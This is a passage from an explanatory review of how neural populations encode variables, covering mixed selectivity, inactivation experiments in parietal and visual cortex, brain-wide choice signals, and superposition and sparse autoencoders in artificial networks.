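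Next, the researchers estimated the dimensionality of the neurons' activity by testing how many ways of splitting the conditions in two a linear readout could learn. If the neurons had only added up the effects of the task, the first object and the second object, their activity could have spanned at most eight dimensions, counting the overall firing level as one. The estimate was close to the maximum of 24.

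Dimensionality fell on trials when the monkeys made mistakes. The objects' identity was about as easy to decode as on correct trials, so the errors don't look like simple forgetting. The fall came from the nonlinear part of the responses, which a linear readout needs for the harder assignments.

*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* reports a similar result in mice doing an XOR task, in which the direction of the reward depended on the combination of an earlier cue and a later one. Neurons in the retrosplenial cortex, an association area, carried 86% less information about this combination on error trials than on correct ones. The drop was smaller in the primary visual cortex. Error trials were scattered among the correct ones and took about as long, so the mice had probably not just stopped paying attention. Neither result shows that the activity causes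 the decision.

### Do the neurons fall into types?

Neurons that mix variables are really difficult to describe when no two mix them in the same way. If the neurons fall into recognisable types, the description can be short. Suppose half the neurons in an area fired only for A under rule 1 and the other half only for B under rule 2. Every neuron would have nonlinear mixed selectivity, yet a researcher could describe the whole area in one sentence. *The implications of categorical and category-free mixed selectivity on representational geometries* (Kaufman, Benna and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes categorical mixing, where neurons fall into types, from category-free mixing, where they do not.

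In *A category-free neural population supports evolving demands during decision-making*, Raposo, Kaufman and Churchland (2014) report no sign of distinct types among neurons in the parietal cortex of rats making decisions based on sights and sounds. They treated each neuron's set of responses as a direction in space and measured the angles between each neuron and its nearest neighbours. If the neurons fell into types, these angles would be smaller than for randomly scattered directions. The population's activity also varied along different dimensions while the rat was deciding and while it was moving, which suggests that one set of neurons can serve both purposes. Churchland told The Transmitter that such an arrangement may be easier for a brain to build, because the wiring doesn't have to connect particular neurons to particular targets.

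The main evidence on the other side also comes from rats. In *Frontal cortex neuron types categorically encode single decision variables*, Hirokawa, Vaughan and colleagues (2019) recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal cortex just above the eyes, in rats that had to weigh what they perceived against the value of the rewards. They sorted the neurons into distinct groups using a clustering procedure that made no assumptions about how rats decide. They then fitted a simple mathematical model to the rats' choices and found that each group's responses matched one variable in the model, such as the rat's confidence in its decision. Neurons that project to the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain, carried a sustained signal of one variable, integrated value.

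Two studies provide some independent support for neuron types in this area. *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards* reports five clusters in the rat's lateral orbitofrontal cortex, whether the researchers grouped neurons by the time course of their firing or by their average response to each task variable. *Categorical encoding of decision variables in orbitofrontal cortex* also reports distinct groups in primates choosing between offers, with neurons encoding the value of an individual offer, the choice itself or the value of the chosen option.

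Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of variables. Confidence should be high after a correct decision about an easy stimulus, low after an error on an easy stimulus, and intermediate for difficult stimuli. A neuron that encodes only confidence would therefore look nonlinear and mixed to a researcher who plotted its firing against difficulty and accuracy. As with unit h2 in the three-bit network, the apparent disorder would come from a missing variable, and plotting the firing against confidence would remove it. Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues found a similar case in the premotor cortex of monkeys. They inferred the state of the whole population over time, together with each neuron's tuning to that state, and found that neurons whose firing looked very varied shared a code for the developing choice.

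This explanation can't account for all mixed selectivity, though. A better list of variables might reveal types that researchers had missed, but Raposo's test looked for groups of similar neurons without requiring anyone to name what the neurons encode. The two teams also studied different areas and tasks, so a fair comparison needs to cover many areas with the same task and method.

### Forty-three regions of the mouse cortex

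Posani, Wang and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional*, using a public dataset from the International Brain Laboratory, a consortium of research groups. The dataset covers 43 regions of the mouse cortex, and the preprint's analysis includes more than 14,000 units (recorded signals that researchers attribute to single neurons). The mice turned a small wheel to move an image to the centre of a screen and received a reward for succeeding.

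The researchers profiled each neuron's responses to sensory, cognitive and movement variables. They tested whether the profiles within a region formed separate clusters or a continuous cloud. Clusters were rare and appeared only in primary sensory areas. Elsewhere, the profiles formed what The Transmitter called "an undefined blob".

Neurons from different regions did differ. When the researchers compared profiles across the whole cortex, they found clusters that followed the anatomical connections between regions. The Zuckerman Institute's announcement of the final paper, *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, adds that a neuron's region can be identified from its responses with surprising accuracy. Posani compares this to a map of voters in which each district has a clear leaning but contains a mixture of opinions.

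Regions with stronger clustering had lower dimensionality. Since the clusters were in primary sensory areas, this supports the idea that activity becomes higher-dimensional further along the hierarchy. Brain imaging in people shows a similar trend. *Content-specific activity in frontoparietal and default-mode networks during prior-guided visual perception* reports how many dimensions were needed to reproduce most of the differences between an area's responses to 33 images. The number was fairly low in early visual areas and much higher in frontoparietal ones. Noise can also raise this number, so less reliable signals from the frontal and parietal areas could explain some of the difference.

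Posani and colleagues also measured separability, the share of possible groupings of conditions that a linear readout could separate. By contrast with dimensionality, it was close to the maximum in every region, including the sensory ones. The two results are compatible because dimensionality depends on how widely activity spreads over different directions, while separability requires only enough spread for a boundary to fit between the groups. When *Nature* published the study in July 2026, the title no longer included "always high-dimensional". The new title, *Rarely categorical and highly separable: how neural representations change along the cortical hierarchy*, fits the uniform separability better.

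The study makes it hard to argue that most cortical neurons belong to neat functional types, but it doesn't refute Hirokawa and colleagues. The mice made a visual decision, whereas the rats also had to weigh the value of rewards. A task in which value matters less may not reveal groups of neurons that differ mainly in how they encode it. Fusi accepts that neurons might respond differently in more emotional, realistic situations. The result also doesn't show that neurons do different jobs in different tasks, which the argument from the 40% figure requires. Researchers usually define mixed selectivity within a single task, as *Task specificity in mouse parietal cortex* points out, and they rarely record the same neurons in several tasks.

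Johnston and colleagues cite evidence of nonlinear mixing in sensory, decision-making and motor areas, so mixing alone doesn't distinguish association cortex. The absence of types is more distinctive. A researcher who understands a few neurons in a primary sensory area can describe many others like them, but in most association areas each new neuron needs its own description.

### Order in the population

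High dimensionality can make generalisation harder. If every combination of conditions produced an unrelated pattern of activity, a linear readout could learn any grouping, but what it learned from some combinations would not apply to the rest. A monkey that had learned to recognise rule 2 with shape A would have to learn to recognise it again with shape B.

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, devised a test for this. They train a linear decoder for a variable on some conditions, test it on conditions it wasn't trained on, and call the variable *abstract* if the decoder succeeds. In the square from the earlier example, the step from rule 1 to rule 2 goes in the same direction for both shapes, so a rule decoder trained only on shape A also works on shape B. This doesn't require any pure neurons. If one neuron fires at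 shape plus rule and another at shape minus rule, both are mixed, but subtracting the second from the first leaves only the rule. Lifting a corner of the square out of the plane lets a linear decoder read out XOR too, and if the distortion is moderate, the rule decoder still generalises. A population can therefore have much of the flexibility of nonlinear mixing and still generalise.

To see whether brains do this, the researchers trained two monkeys on four images. Each image required the monkey either to release a button or to keep holding it, and a correct response earned juice for two images but not for the other two. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct responses and rewards changed for all four images at once, without any signal. The monkeys had to infer which of the two sets of rules, or contexts, was in force, and they did. After seeing one or more images under the new rules, they performed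 above chance on images they had not yet seen in that context.

The recordings covered 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus, dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and anterior cingulate cortex. Four images in two contexts make eight conditions, which can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. If the eight points formed a perfect cube, a linear readout could make only 7 of these divisions without error. In the recordings, most of the 35 were decodable in all three areas. Very few were abstract, but just before a new image appeared, the abstract ones included the context and whether the previous trial had brought a reward. Neurons that responded to only one variable were rare, and the abstract format did not depend on them in particular.

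Ordinary decoding could not reveal this difference. After the image appeared, a decoder trained on every condition could identify the context from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with about 90% accuracy, but a decoder tested on conditions left out of its training did no better than chance. Shortly before the image appeared, ordinary decoding from the anterior cingulate cortex was about as accurate, and decoding of new conditions was still about 80% accurate.

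The evidence for a link to behaviour is weaker. On error trials, generalisation for context fell significantly in all three areas, by 7 to 11 percentage points. Ordinary decoding fell by 5 to 7 points on average, which was not significant, but its estimates were much less certain. The data therefore don't show that generalisation follows the monkeys' performance more closely than ordinary decoding does.

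Other studies have found similar order. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action*, monkeys judged whether two numbers were the same. Some prefrontal neurons responded to a single variable and others to a combination, and a decoder could read the decision even for new pairs of numbers. *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons* (2024) reports abstract representations in recordings of single neurons in people.

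Bernardi and colleagues found the clearest contrast between the two kinds of decoding in a small artificial network. They trained it on images of the handwritten digits 1 to 8 to report whether each digit was odd or even, and whether it was larger than 4. There are 35 ways to split the eight digits into two groups of four, and the task required only two of them. A decoder reading the second of the network's two hidden layers could make all 35 splits almost perfectly, but only the two that the network had learned to report were abstract.

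Describing association cortex one neuron at a time fails because most neurons there respond to combinations of variables and few resemble each other. But this mixed selectivity often helps population decoders, even simple linear ones, recover variables that can't be read from any single neuron. When mixed selectivity lets a decoder recover nearly every possible grouping of the conditions, the decoder's success with one grouping is weak evidence that the animal uses it.

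## Do brain signals that track a decision cause it?

Association cortex can carry much information that an animal doesn't use, so neuroscientists test whether the animal uses a decoded signal by silencing the neurons that carry it. They have done this most thoroughly for simple decisions about visual motion. Neurons in one parietal area track these decisions so closely that, in an influential model, they add up the evidence. Yet when experimenters silenced the area, monkeys sometimes decided as well as before, and researchers still disagree about what this means.

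### Choice probability

In the standard experiment, a monkey watches a patch of moving elements, judges their overall direction, and looks at one of two targets to report its answer. Neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), a visual area of the cortex, respond to motion in a preferred direction. Neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), part of the parietal association cortex, fire when the monkey is about to look at a particular part of the visual field. As the monkey watches the motion, an LIP neuron's firing rate rises if the evidence favours the target in its part of the field and falls if the evidence favours the other target. Stronger motion makes the firing rate change faster.

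This pattern could just follow the stimulus. To rule that out, experimenters measure *choice probability*. They show the same ambiguous stimulus many times, and the monkey answers "left" on some trials and "right" on others. Any consistent difference in a neuron's firing between these two groups must relate to the choice. Choice probability is the chance that the neuron fired more on a random trial in which the monkey chose the neuron's preferred option than on a random trial in which it chose the other option.

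Suppose a neuron that responds most to rightward motion fires 11, 13 and 15 spikes on three trials when a monkey answers "right", and 10, 12 and 14 spikes on three trials when it answers "left". The "right" trial has more spikes in six of the nine possible pairs, so the choice probability is 0.67. A neuron unrelated to the choice would score 0.5. Even a perfect score would not show whether the firing influenced the choice or the choice influenced the firing, because the experimenter does not randomise the monkey's answers.

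### Silencing MT and LIP

In *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016) measured choice probability in both areas and then silenced each area in the same two monkeys. They injected muscimol through a thin tube and used electrodes about a millimetre away to confirm that the neurons had stopped firing. They estimate that each injection silenced tissue out to at least 2.5 mm.

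| | MT | LIP |
|---|---|---|
| Mean choice probability | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Sessions with silencing | 6 | 21 |
| Loss of sensitivity to motion | 68.5% | 3.7% (not significant) |

Sensitivity here is the slope of the curve relating motion strength to the monkey's choices. Silencing MT made the monkeys much worse at judging motion in the affected part of the visual field. Their performance recovered when the experimenters moved the stimulus elsewhere in the same session, so the drug had not just made them drowsy.

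The experimenters put one of the two targets in the part of the visual field covered by the silenced LIP neurons, the arrangement that had produced the strong choice signals. Silencing LIP did not measurably reduce the monkeys' sensitivity or bias their choices towards one side. The monkeys also weighted early and late parts of the stimulus as they had before.

The injections into LIP did affect behaviour on another task, so a failed injection does not explain why motion judgements were unaffected. In that task, the monkeys saw two brief flashes and later chose which of the two remembered locations to look at. With LIP silenced in one hemisphere, they chose the location on the opposite side 8.9% less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate.

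The area with the weaker correlation can be the more important one. Suppose the brain adds up the firing of 100 neurons with independent noise, and the monkey answers "right" whenever the total is above average. Together these neurons determine every choice, but each has a correlation of only 0.1 with the total. If the noise is normally distributed, each neuron's choice probability is about 0.545. Now suppose another neuron receives a noisy copy of the total and influences nothing. If its correlation with the total is 0.44, its choice probability is 0.70. Real MT neurons share some of their noise, so this calculation is not a model of the experiment, but it shows why choice probability is a poor guide to causal importance.

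Katz and colleagues looked for signs that other tissue was making up for the loss. They found no trend in performance within or across sessions. In six further sessions, they put both targets on the side opposite the silenced LIP to reduce any help from the other hemisphere, and again saw no clear change. They concluded that LIP's decision signals do not appear critical for these judgements, though they noted that other areas might work in parallel and make LIP unnecessary.

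### A hidden influence in rats

A year earlier, Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015) had found a similar gap between correlation and effect in rats. In *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, they trained 14 rats to listen to clicks from two speakers and then choose the side that had produced more. Neurons in the rats' posterior parietal cortex ramp up as the evidence accumulates, much as LIP neurons do, and so do neurons in the frontal orienting fields, an area involved in planning turning movements.

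Silencing the frontal area in one hemisphere made accuracy 52 percentage points higher for the silenced side than for the opposite side, where the rats performed at chance even on the easiest trials. Silencing the parietal cortex produced a gap of only 4.2 points, which was not significant, and even much larger doses of the drug produced no clear bias. But on trials without clicks, when the rats could choose either side for a reward, the same parietal injections shifted their choices by 26% towards the silenced side.

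Erlich and colleagues then silenced the frontal area in both hemispheres and the parietal cortex in one. This time the parietal injection produced a 15.1% bias in decisions about clicks, an effect that silencing one area at a time would have missed. They suggest that the parietal cortex weakly influences these decisions, but that a stronger frontal signal normally overrides this influence.

The effect of silencing the frontal area was easier to detect but still hard to interpret. Erlich and colleagues fitted a detailed model of how rats add up clicks, then looked for the single change to the model that best reproduced the effect of silencing one side. The best-fitting change left the adding-up intact, but after the rat had chosen the side opposite the silenced one, the change reversed that choice about half the time. With both sides silenced, the rats behaved as if they retained evidence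 for only about 0.25 seconds, compared with about 0.8 seconds normally. The frontal area might therefore help to accumulate the evidence, or it might only pass on the result from an accumulator elsewhere. Knowing that its neurons track the evidence and that the behaviour depends on them isn't enough to tell what they compute.

Other areas also contribute to such decisions. *Causal contribution and dynamical encoding in the striatum during evidence accumulation* reports that rats need part of the striatum to perform the click task normally. *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex* reports that silencing different cortical areas in mice accumulating visual evidence disrupted their use of that evidence over different timescales.

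### Which part of the decision?

In the monkey experiment, Katz and colleagues placed a target, rather than the motion, in the part of the visual field covered by the silenced LIP neurons. They noted that nobody had yet silenced LIP with the motion placed there instead. If LIP helps the monkey evaluate what it sees more than choose where to look, their experiment would have missed much of LIP's contribution.

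In *Posterior parietal cortex plays a causal role in perceptual and categorical decisions*, Zhou and Freedman (2019) silenced the lateral intraparietal area (LIP). According to *Nonlinear feedback modulation contributes to the optimization of flexible decision-making*, this showed that LIP plays a causal role in flexible visual decisions and is more involved in evaluating the stimulus than in selecting the action. In UChicago Medicine's *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions*, Freedman calls the parietal cortex "an important hub for guiding decisions".

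This explanation narrows the earlier null result but doesn't overturn it. The strong choice signals in the 2016 experiment came from neurons that responded to the target's location, and silencing those neurons didn't impair the judgement. LIP could contribute to a decision through its responses to the stimulus, and its best-known decision signal could still be a by-product.

### A deficit that fades

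Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) replied directly in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*. They suspected that the earlier experiments had silenced too little of LIP and that the surrounding neurons had taken over. They first mapped the neurons that stay active while a monkey remembers where to look, and found them spread over 6 to 10 mm from front to back. They then aimed to silence most of that region in one hemisphere, and the affected volume was about 1.5 times as large as in the earlier work.

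Two of their four monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and the other two reported which of two flashes, left or right, came first. Three monkeys received muscimol. In the fourth, the researchers used a virus to give LIP neurons an inhibitory receptor, which they could activate with a drug injected under the skin.

In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys chose the side opposite the silenced LIP less often than before. This bias then faded and was nearly gone by about trial 500. The decline was clear in three monkeys and borderline in the other (p = 0.06). In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the initial bias also weakened from one session to the next. The fourth showed no detectable trend across sessions, but its dose varied between them, which may have hidden one.

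The silenced neurons remained silent throughout each session, so the recovery did not come from them. In a simple test at the end, two monkeys could choose a treat on either side, and both still strongly favoured the side of the silenced LIP. Something had compensated for the loss in the trained task but not more generally. Jeurissen and colleagues don't know whether the compensation came from the rest of LIP, the LIP in the other hemisphere, or another association area.

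Fading alone can't explain why Katz and colleagues found no effect. Their sessions had a median of 409 trials, and they looked for changes over time, so they should have detected an early bias of the same size. The smaller injections must also have left enough LIP neurons active that the monkeys compensated faster or the initial effect was weaker. That is plausible, but Jeurissen and colleagues did not test it by giving the same monkeys small and large injections. They add that the conspicuous moving elements in the earlier display may have discouraged monkeys from accumulating evidence over time. Katz and colleagues also found no impairment with the traditional moving dots, but they tried these in only two experiments.

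The new result also doesn't establish that LIP adds up the evidence. Silencing LIP mainly biased the monkeys against one side and had inconsistent effects on their sensitivity. This bias resembles neglect, in which people with damage to one side of the brain ignore things on the opposite side. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that silencing one LIP should mainly produce a bias, since the intact LIP in the other hemisphere represents evidence for both answers. Their experiment therefore shows that LIP influences the choice, but not whether it does so through accumulated evidence or a general preference for one side of space.

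### What a null result can show

Silencing an area tests whether an animal can still perform a task without it, not whether the area normally contributes. Suppose two areas both compute the direction of motion and either is enough to guide the eyes. Silencing either one alone changes nothing, but silencing both abolishes the judgement. A researcher who tested them separately would wrongly conclude that neither takes part. The rats' parietal cortex behaved somewhat like this, since its influence on decisions about clicks became clear only once the frontal area was out of action.

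Compensation creates a similar problem even if the areas did not originally duplicate one another, because the rest of the brain can change how it uses the remaining signals. This can happen quickly, and in sensory areas too. Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018), in *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, used light to suppress neurons in MT and found that the effect on decisions was only transient. (Artificial networks can also make up for a component that a researcher removes.)

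Impaired behaviour after silencing a brain area also doesn't prove that the area performs the function. Jeurissen and colleagues point to earlier work in which silencing one area impaired behaviour even though that area was not necessarily responsible. Silencing it can disturb a distant area that performs the function and normally receives input from it.

Null results can still be evidence against a causal role. If researchers could always appeal to compensation, they could defend any favoured area against contrary evidence. The case for compensation in LIP is stronger because researchers observed an impairment and watched it disappear while the neurons stayed silent. A null result counts more strongly against a causal role when nobody has seen even a temporary impairment and silencing other areas likely to compensate at the same time changes nothing.

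### Choice signals that survive silencing

Another approach is to silence an area with a drug and check whether its choice signals disappear. The drug stops local neurons from firing, so firing can't be used for this check. Researchers can instead use the *local field potential*, a combined electrical signal that an electrode picks up from the surrounding tissue. This signal includes the effects of input from other areas, and part of it remains after the drug is given.

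*Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (Hou, Laamerad and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed recordings from four monkeys in 14 sessions. Two monkeys judged the direction of motion while electrodes recorded from MT. The other two distinguished circular from radial patterns while electrodes recorded from V4, a visual area involved in perceiving form. In each session, the experimenters recorded before and after injecting muscimol, which stopped local firing and made the monkeys worse at the task. The field potentials persisted, with about 76% less power.

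The researchers divided the field potentials into frequency bands and calculated choice probability from the power in each band, using the period from 50 to 250 ms after the stimulus appeared:

| Frequency band | Choice probability before silencing | Choice probability after silencing |
|---|---|---|
| High gamma (70–150 Hz) | 0.521 | 0.501 |
| Low gamma (30–70 Hz) | 0.526 | 0.521 |
| Alpha and beta (5–30 Hz) | Varied between monkeys | Varied between monkeys |

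The high-gamma choice signal fell to chance in both areas, while the low-gamma signal remained in both, with no significant change. The signals at the lowest frequencies were inconsistent, but they seemed to depend partly on the outcome of the previous trial. In three of the four monkeys, choice probability just before the stimulus was higher after an unrewarded trial than after a rewarded one. After silencing, this difference appeared in all four.

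The surviving low-gamma signal is the most informative result. The local neurons had stopped firing, so they could not have passed this signal on to the rest of the brain, and it must have reflected input from elsewhere. That input may be feedback from areas involved in the decision, or noise that MT or V4 shares with other visual areas. In the second case, those other areas could still help to cause the choice, so the result rules out a causal role only for this local activity.

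The monkeys' poorer performance is better evidence that MT and V4 contribute to the decision than the disappearance of the high-gamma signal is. Hou and colleagues interpret the disappearance as a sign that high-gamma activity reflects sensory signals that contribute to the decision. But high-gamma power closely follows local firing, so it might have lost its relation to choice even if the firing had only reflected a decision made elsewhere.

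The choice signals also did not differ reliably in timing. Before silencing, they appeared after about 101 ms in high gamma, 110 ms in low gamma and 116 ms in the lowest band. Researchers often expect feedback to arrive later than sensory input, but without silencing, they could not have told from these times which signals depended on local firing.

### Choice signals across the whole brain

These experiments focused on areas that researchers already suspected. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Angelaki, Benson and colleagues, 2025) reports the International Brain Laboratory's recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories, which all used the wheel-turning task from Posani and colleagues' study. The image could start on the left or right of the screen, and the side was partly predictable because the image appeared on one side 80% of the time for a block of trials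 before the odds reversed.

The dataset contains 621,733 recorded neurons, although this count includes signals that mix several neurons, and 75,708 of them passed strict tests for being single cells. The main analysis covered 201 regions. The researchers trained decoders for each region and separately tested single neurons, comparing trials that differed in one variable while the others stayed the same:

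| Variable | Regions where a decoder succeeded | Regions with significant single-neuron responses |
|---|---|---|
| Side of the image | 40 of 201 | 19 of 201 |
| Choice | 172 of 201 | 120 of 201 |
| Reward or error | 198 of 201 | 193 of 201 |

The choice decoders used activity from the last 100 ms before the wheel began to move, so the signals could not be a response to the movement. Some of these decoders may have relied on signals for the image or the block, both of which help to predict the choice. The single-neuron test controls for this, and it still found choice signals in well over half the regions. But it can miss weak signals spread over many neurons, so the difference between 172 and 120 may include real choice signals as well as false positives.

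Some of the strongest choice signals were in the midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, while many cortical areas had weaker ones. At least in this task, a strong choice signal does not distinguish association cortex from the rest of the brain. A researcher recording from only one region would very often have found that it "encodes the decision".

Recordings can't show which of these regions the mouse needs. Each choice also corresponds to a particular turn of the wheel, so the activity might help to form the decision, prepare the movement, or carry a copy of the movement command to other areas. Angelaki and colleagues accept that their data can't establish whether the different systems make specific contributions. But they also argue that the data rule out models in which only a limited set of systems supports the behaviour. Recordings alone don't justify that conclusion, because many of the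 regions could receive the choice from a few others without contributing to the behaviour.

### Lesions in a system with known workings

Even complete data on which parts are necessary may not explain how a system works. Jonas and Kording tested this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) using the MOS 6502, a processor from early home computers. Engineers know how the chip works at every level. A simulation reproduces all 3,510 of its transistors, so an experimenter can record them all and remove any of them. The researchers treated the start-up of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

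They removed each transistor in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. The other 385 were necessary for some games but not others. Transistors carry out basic operations such as adding numbers, and a game fails without one because it happens to use that operation. The experiment correctly identifies which transistors each game needs, but the usual logic of lesion studies would label one that only Donkey Kong needs a "Donkey Kong transistor", which is misleading about what it does.

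Correlational methods misled in other ways. Some transistors had clear tuning curves for the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of the five examples shown directly helped set it. Average activity in different parts of the chip showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, but these were by-products of the computation. The researchers also applied Granger causality, which tests whether one signal's past helps predict another signal's future. The test correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, where results collect. But in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

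Some methods did recover real signals. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six components, several matched the processor's clock or the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory. But knowing only this would leave someone far from understanding how the chip runs a program.

The comparison between a processor and a brain is limited because brain areas may be more specialised than small groups of transistors, and a chip has no plasticity to compensate for damage. The lesions were also harder to interpret because starting a game uses many operations at once. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. Neuroscientists try to design tasks that similarly isolate one function, but even a judgement about moving dots requires an animal to see the motion, accumulate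 evidence, remember the targets and prepare an eye movement.

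## Are middle layers the hardest to read, and do they resemble association cortex?

If the middle layers of artificial networks resemble association cortex, they should be hard to read in a similar way. The evidence for this depends on how readability is measured. In language models, single units seem hardest to interpret near the input, while probes for meaning often work best in the middle layers. Middle layers also predict activity in the brain's language areas well, but this is weaker evidence of resemblance than it seems.

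### Units with several meanings

Researchers call a unit *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes examples that Dreyer and colleagues found in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the image-classification network that Alain and Bengio probed. One unit responded to lipstick and wild boars, and another to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground.

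In image networks, units may become more polysemantic towards the output. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) scored the units in two blocks of an image network for polysemanticity. The median unit in the later block scored higher than three-quarters of the units in the earlier one.

Language models seem to show a different pattern. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, searched for more than 100 properties of text in seven models of up to 6.9 billion weights. They used sparse probes, which are linear probes restricted to a few units or only one.

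In the early layers, the researchers looked for units that detect compound terms such as "social security". They found many that responded to the whole term but not to either word in other contexts. These units looked specialised, but when the researchers tested them on far more text, each responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. No single unit identified "social security" reliably, but the sum of three units separated it almost perfectly from every other phrase in the data.

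Some units in the middle layers seemed to have one meaning each. One responded to French text, and another to code in the programming language Go. Setting such a unit to zero made the model worse at predicting text of that kind and hardly affected other text. Zeroing one French unit raised the prediction error on French by 8% in the smallest model but by only 0.2% in the largest.

The evidence for this difference between layers has two weaknesses. Gurnee and colleagues point out that they can't prove a unit has only one meaning, because it might also respond to something too rare to appear in their samples. They also had to infer the extent of polysemanticity in each layer from a pattern in the weights that theory links to polysemantic units. This pattern was much stronger in the first quarter of the layers, but polysemantic units also occur deeper in the network. *DUNE* (2026) describes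 one in layer 16 of a small Gemma model that responds to passages about chemistry, biology and software.

### Three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic units is superposition. A layer can represent more features than it has units if the features have overlapping directions. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, illustrate the idea with three features (horse, car and cat) and two units. Suppose the three directions are 120 degrees apart:

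horse = (1, 0)
car = (−0.5, 0.87)
cat = (−0.5, −0.87)

If a picture contains several of these things, their directions add up. A later layer reads out a feature by multiplying each unit's activation by the matching number in that feature's direction and adding the results.

| In the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Horse readout | Car readout | Cat readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
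| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Cat | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |
| Horse and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither unit represents a single thing, and unit 1 responds the same way to a car and a cat. But if the later layer treats negative readouts as zero, it can identify any one of the three perfectly when it appears alone. With a horse and a car in the same picture, both readouts fall to half strength. With all three, the directions cancel out and every readout is zero, as it would be for an empty picture.

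Superposition therefore works well only for features that rarely occur together. Gurnee and colleagues note that compound terms are ideal for this, because only one two-word phrase can end at any given word. The middle-layer units for French or Go, by contrast, represent properties that apply to nearly every word in a passage. The researchers suggest that interference with such a property would do enough harm to justify giving it its own unit.

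### What sparse autoencoders recover

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that researchers train to find these directions without labels. It converts an activation x into a list of feature values f, then rebuilds the activation from the list:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)
x̂ = Df + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and E, b, D and c are numbers that training adjusts. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and the list of features is usually much longer than the list of units. In a common version, training minimises

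|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the values in f).

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activation, and the second penalises using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them.

Suppose an autoencoder has learned the horse, car and cat directions, with b and c at zero. The horse activation (1, 0) then gives f = (1, 0, 0), from which the autoencoder rebuilds the activation exactly. The autoencoder thus recovers three separate features from two units that mix them.

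The outcome also depends on which things occur together in the data. The activation for a horse and a car together, (0.5, 0.87), has the same length as the activation for either one alone. If every direction in D has length 1, a single "horse and car" feature can reconstruct this activation at half the penalty of two separate features. An autoencoder with room in its dictionary could therefore learn the pair as a single feature, even though the network built the activation from two parts.

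Researchers still have to work out what each feature means, usually from the inputs that activate it most, and account for the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Like PCA, the method works from recorded activity alone, so finding a feature doesn't show that the network uses it.

Klindt and colleagues tested whether directions are easier to interpret than single units. They scored each unit or direction in an early layer of a ResNet-50 by the similarity of the five images that activated it most. Directions from a simple clustering method scored higher than both single units and directions from a sparse autoencoder. But the clustering directions also scored higher than single units in untrained networks, so some of the advantage must come from the images or the architecture rather than from learned features.

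They found the same advantage for clusters in recordings from 449 sites in macaque inferior temporal cortex, a late visual area. Some clusters corresponded to faces, round objects or keyboard keys. This suggests that the brain may use superposition too, though the result for untrained networks is a reason for caution here too.

### How superposition differs from mixed selectivity

Klindt and colleagues connect superposition with mixed selectivity, and both make a single unit look disordered. But superposition is not the same as the nonlinear mixing that helps a monkey's prefrontal neurons support complex tasks. In the example above, unit 1 is simply

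horse − 0.5 × car − 0.5 × cat.

This is linear mixed selectivity. The mixing comes from fitting three features into two dimensions, and choosing better directions removes it. A neuron with nonlinear mixed selectivity, such as one that fires only for shape B under rule 2, adds the extra dimension that a linear readout needs to compute an XOR.

An experimenter can distinguish superposition from nonlinear mixing by presenting the variables separately and together. If a unit only superposes two features, its response to both equals the sum of its responses to each, at least before its own nonlinear function is applied. With nonlinear mixing, the response to both differs from that sum. No choice of directions will turn the combination back into separate variables, so the researcher has to count the combination itself among the things the population represents.

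A single unit can show both nonlinear mixed selectivity and superposition. For example, an early-layer unit that responds to "social security" but to neither word alone has nonlinear mixed selectivity for words. The same unit also responds to many other phrases, so the phrases are in superposition. Whether such a unit looks like an example of mixed selectivity or superposition depends on whether the researcher counts words or phrases as features.

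Sparse probing doesn't always reveal the difference either. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a probe for living female footballers that fails with one unit and succeeds with three. The three units might be polysemantic, with the feature spread across them. Or each might have a single meaning, one for "living", one for "female" and one for "plays football".

### Which layers do probes read best?

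A probe can combine many units, so a layer can be easy to read even when its units are tangled. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used the activations from every layer of several language models to perform 32 tasks, such as classifying texts and grouping similar ones. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the final one. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the model.

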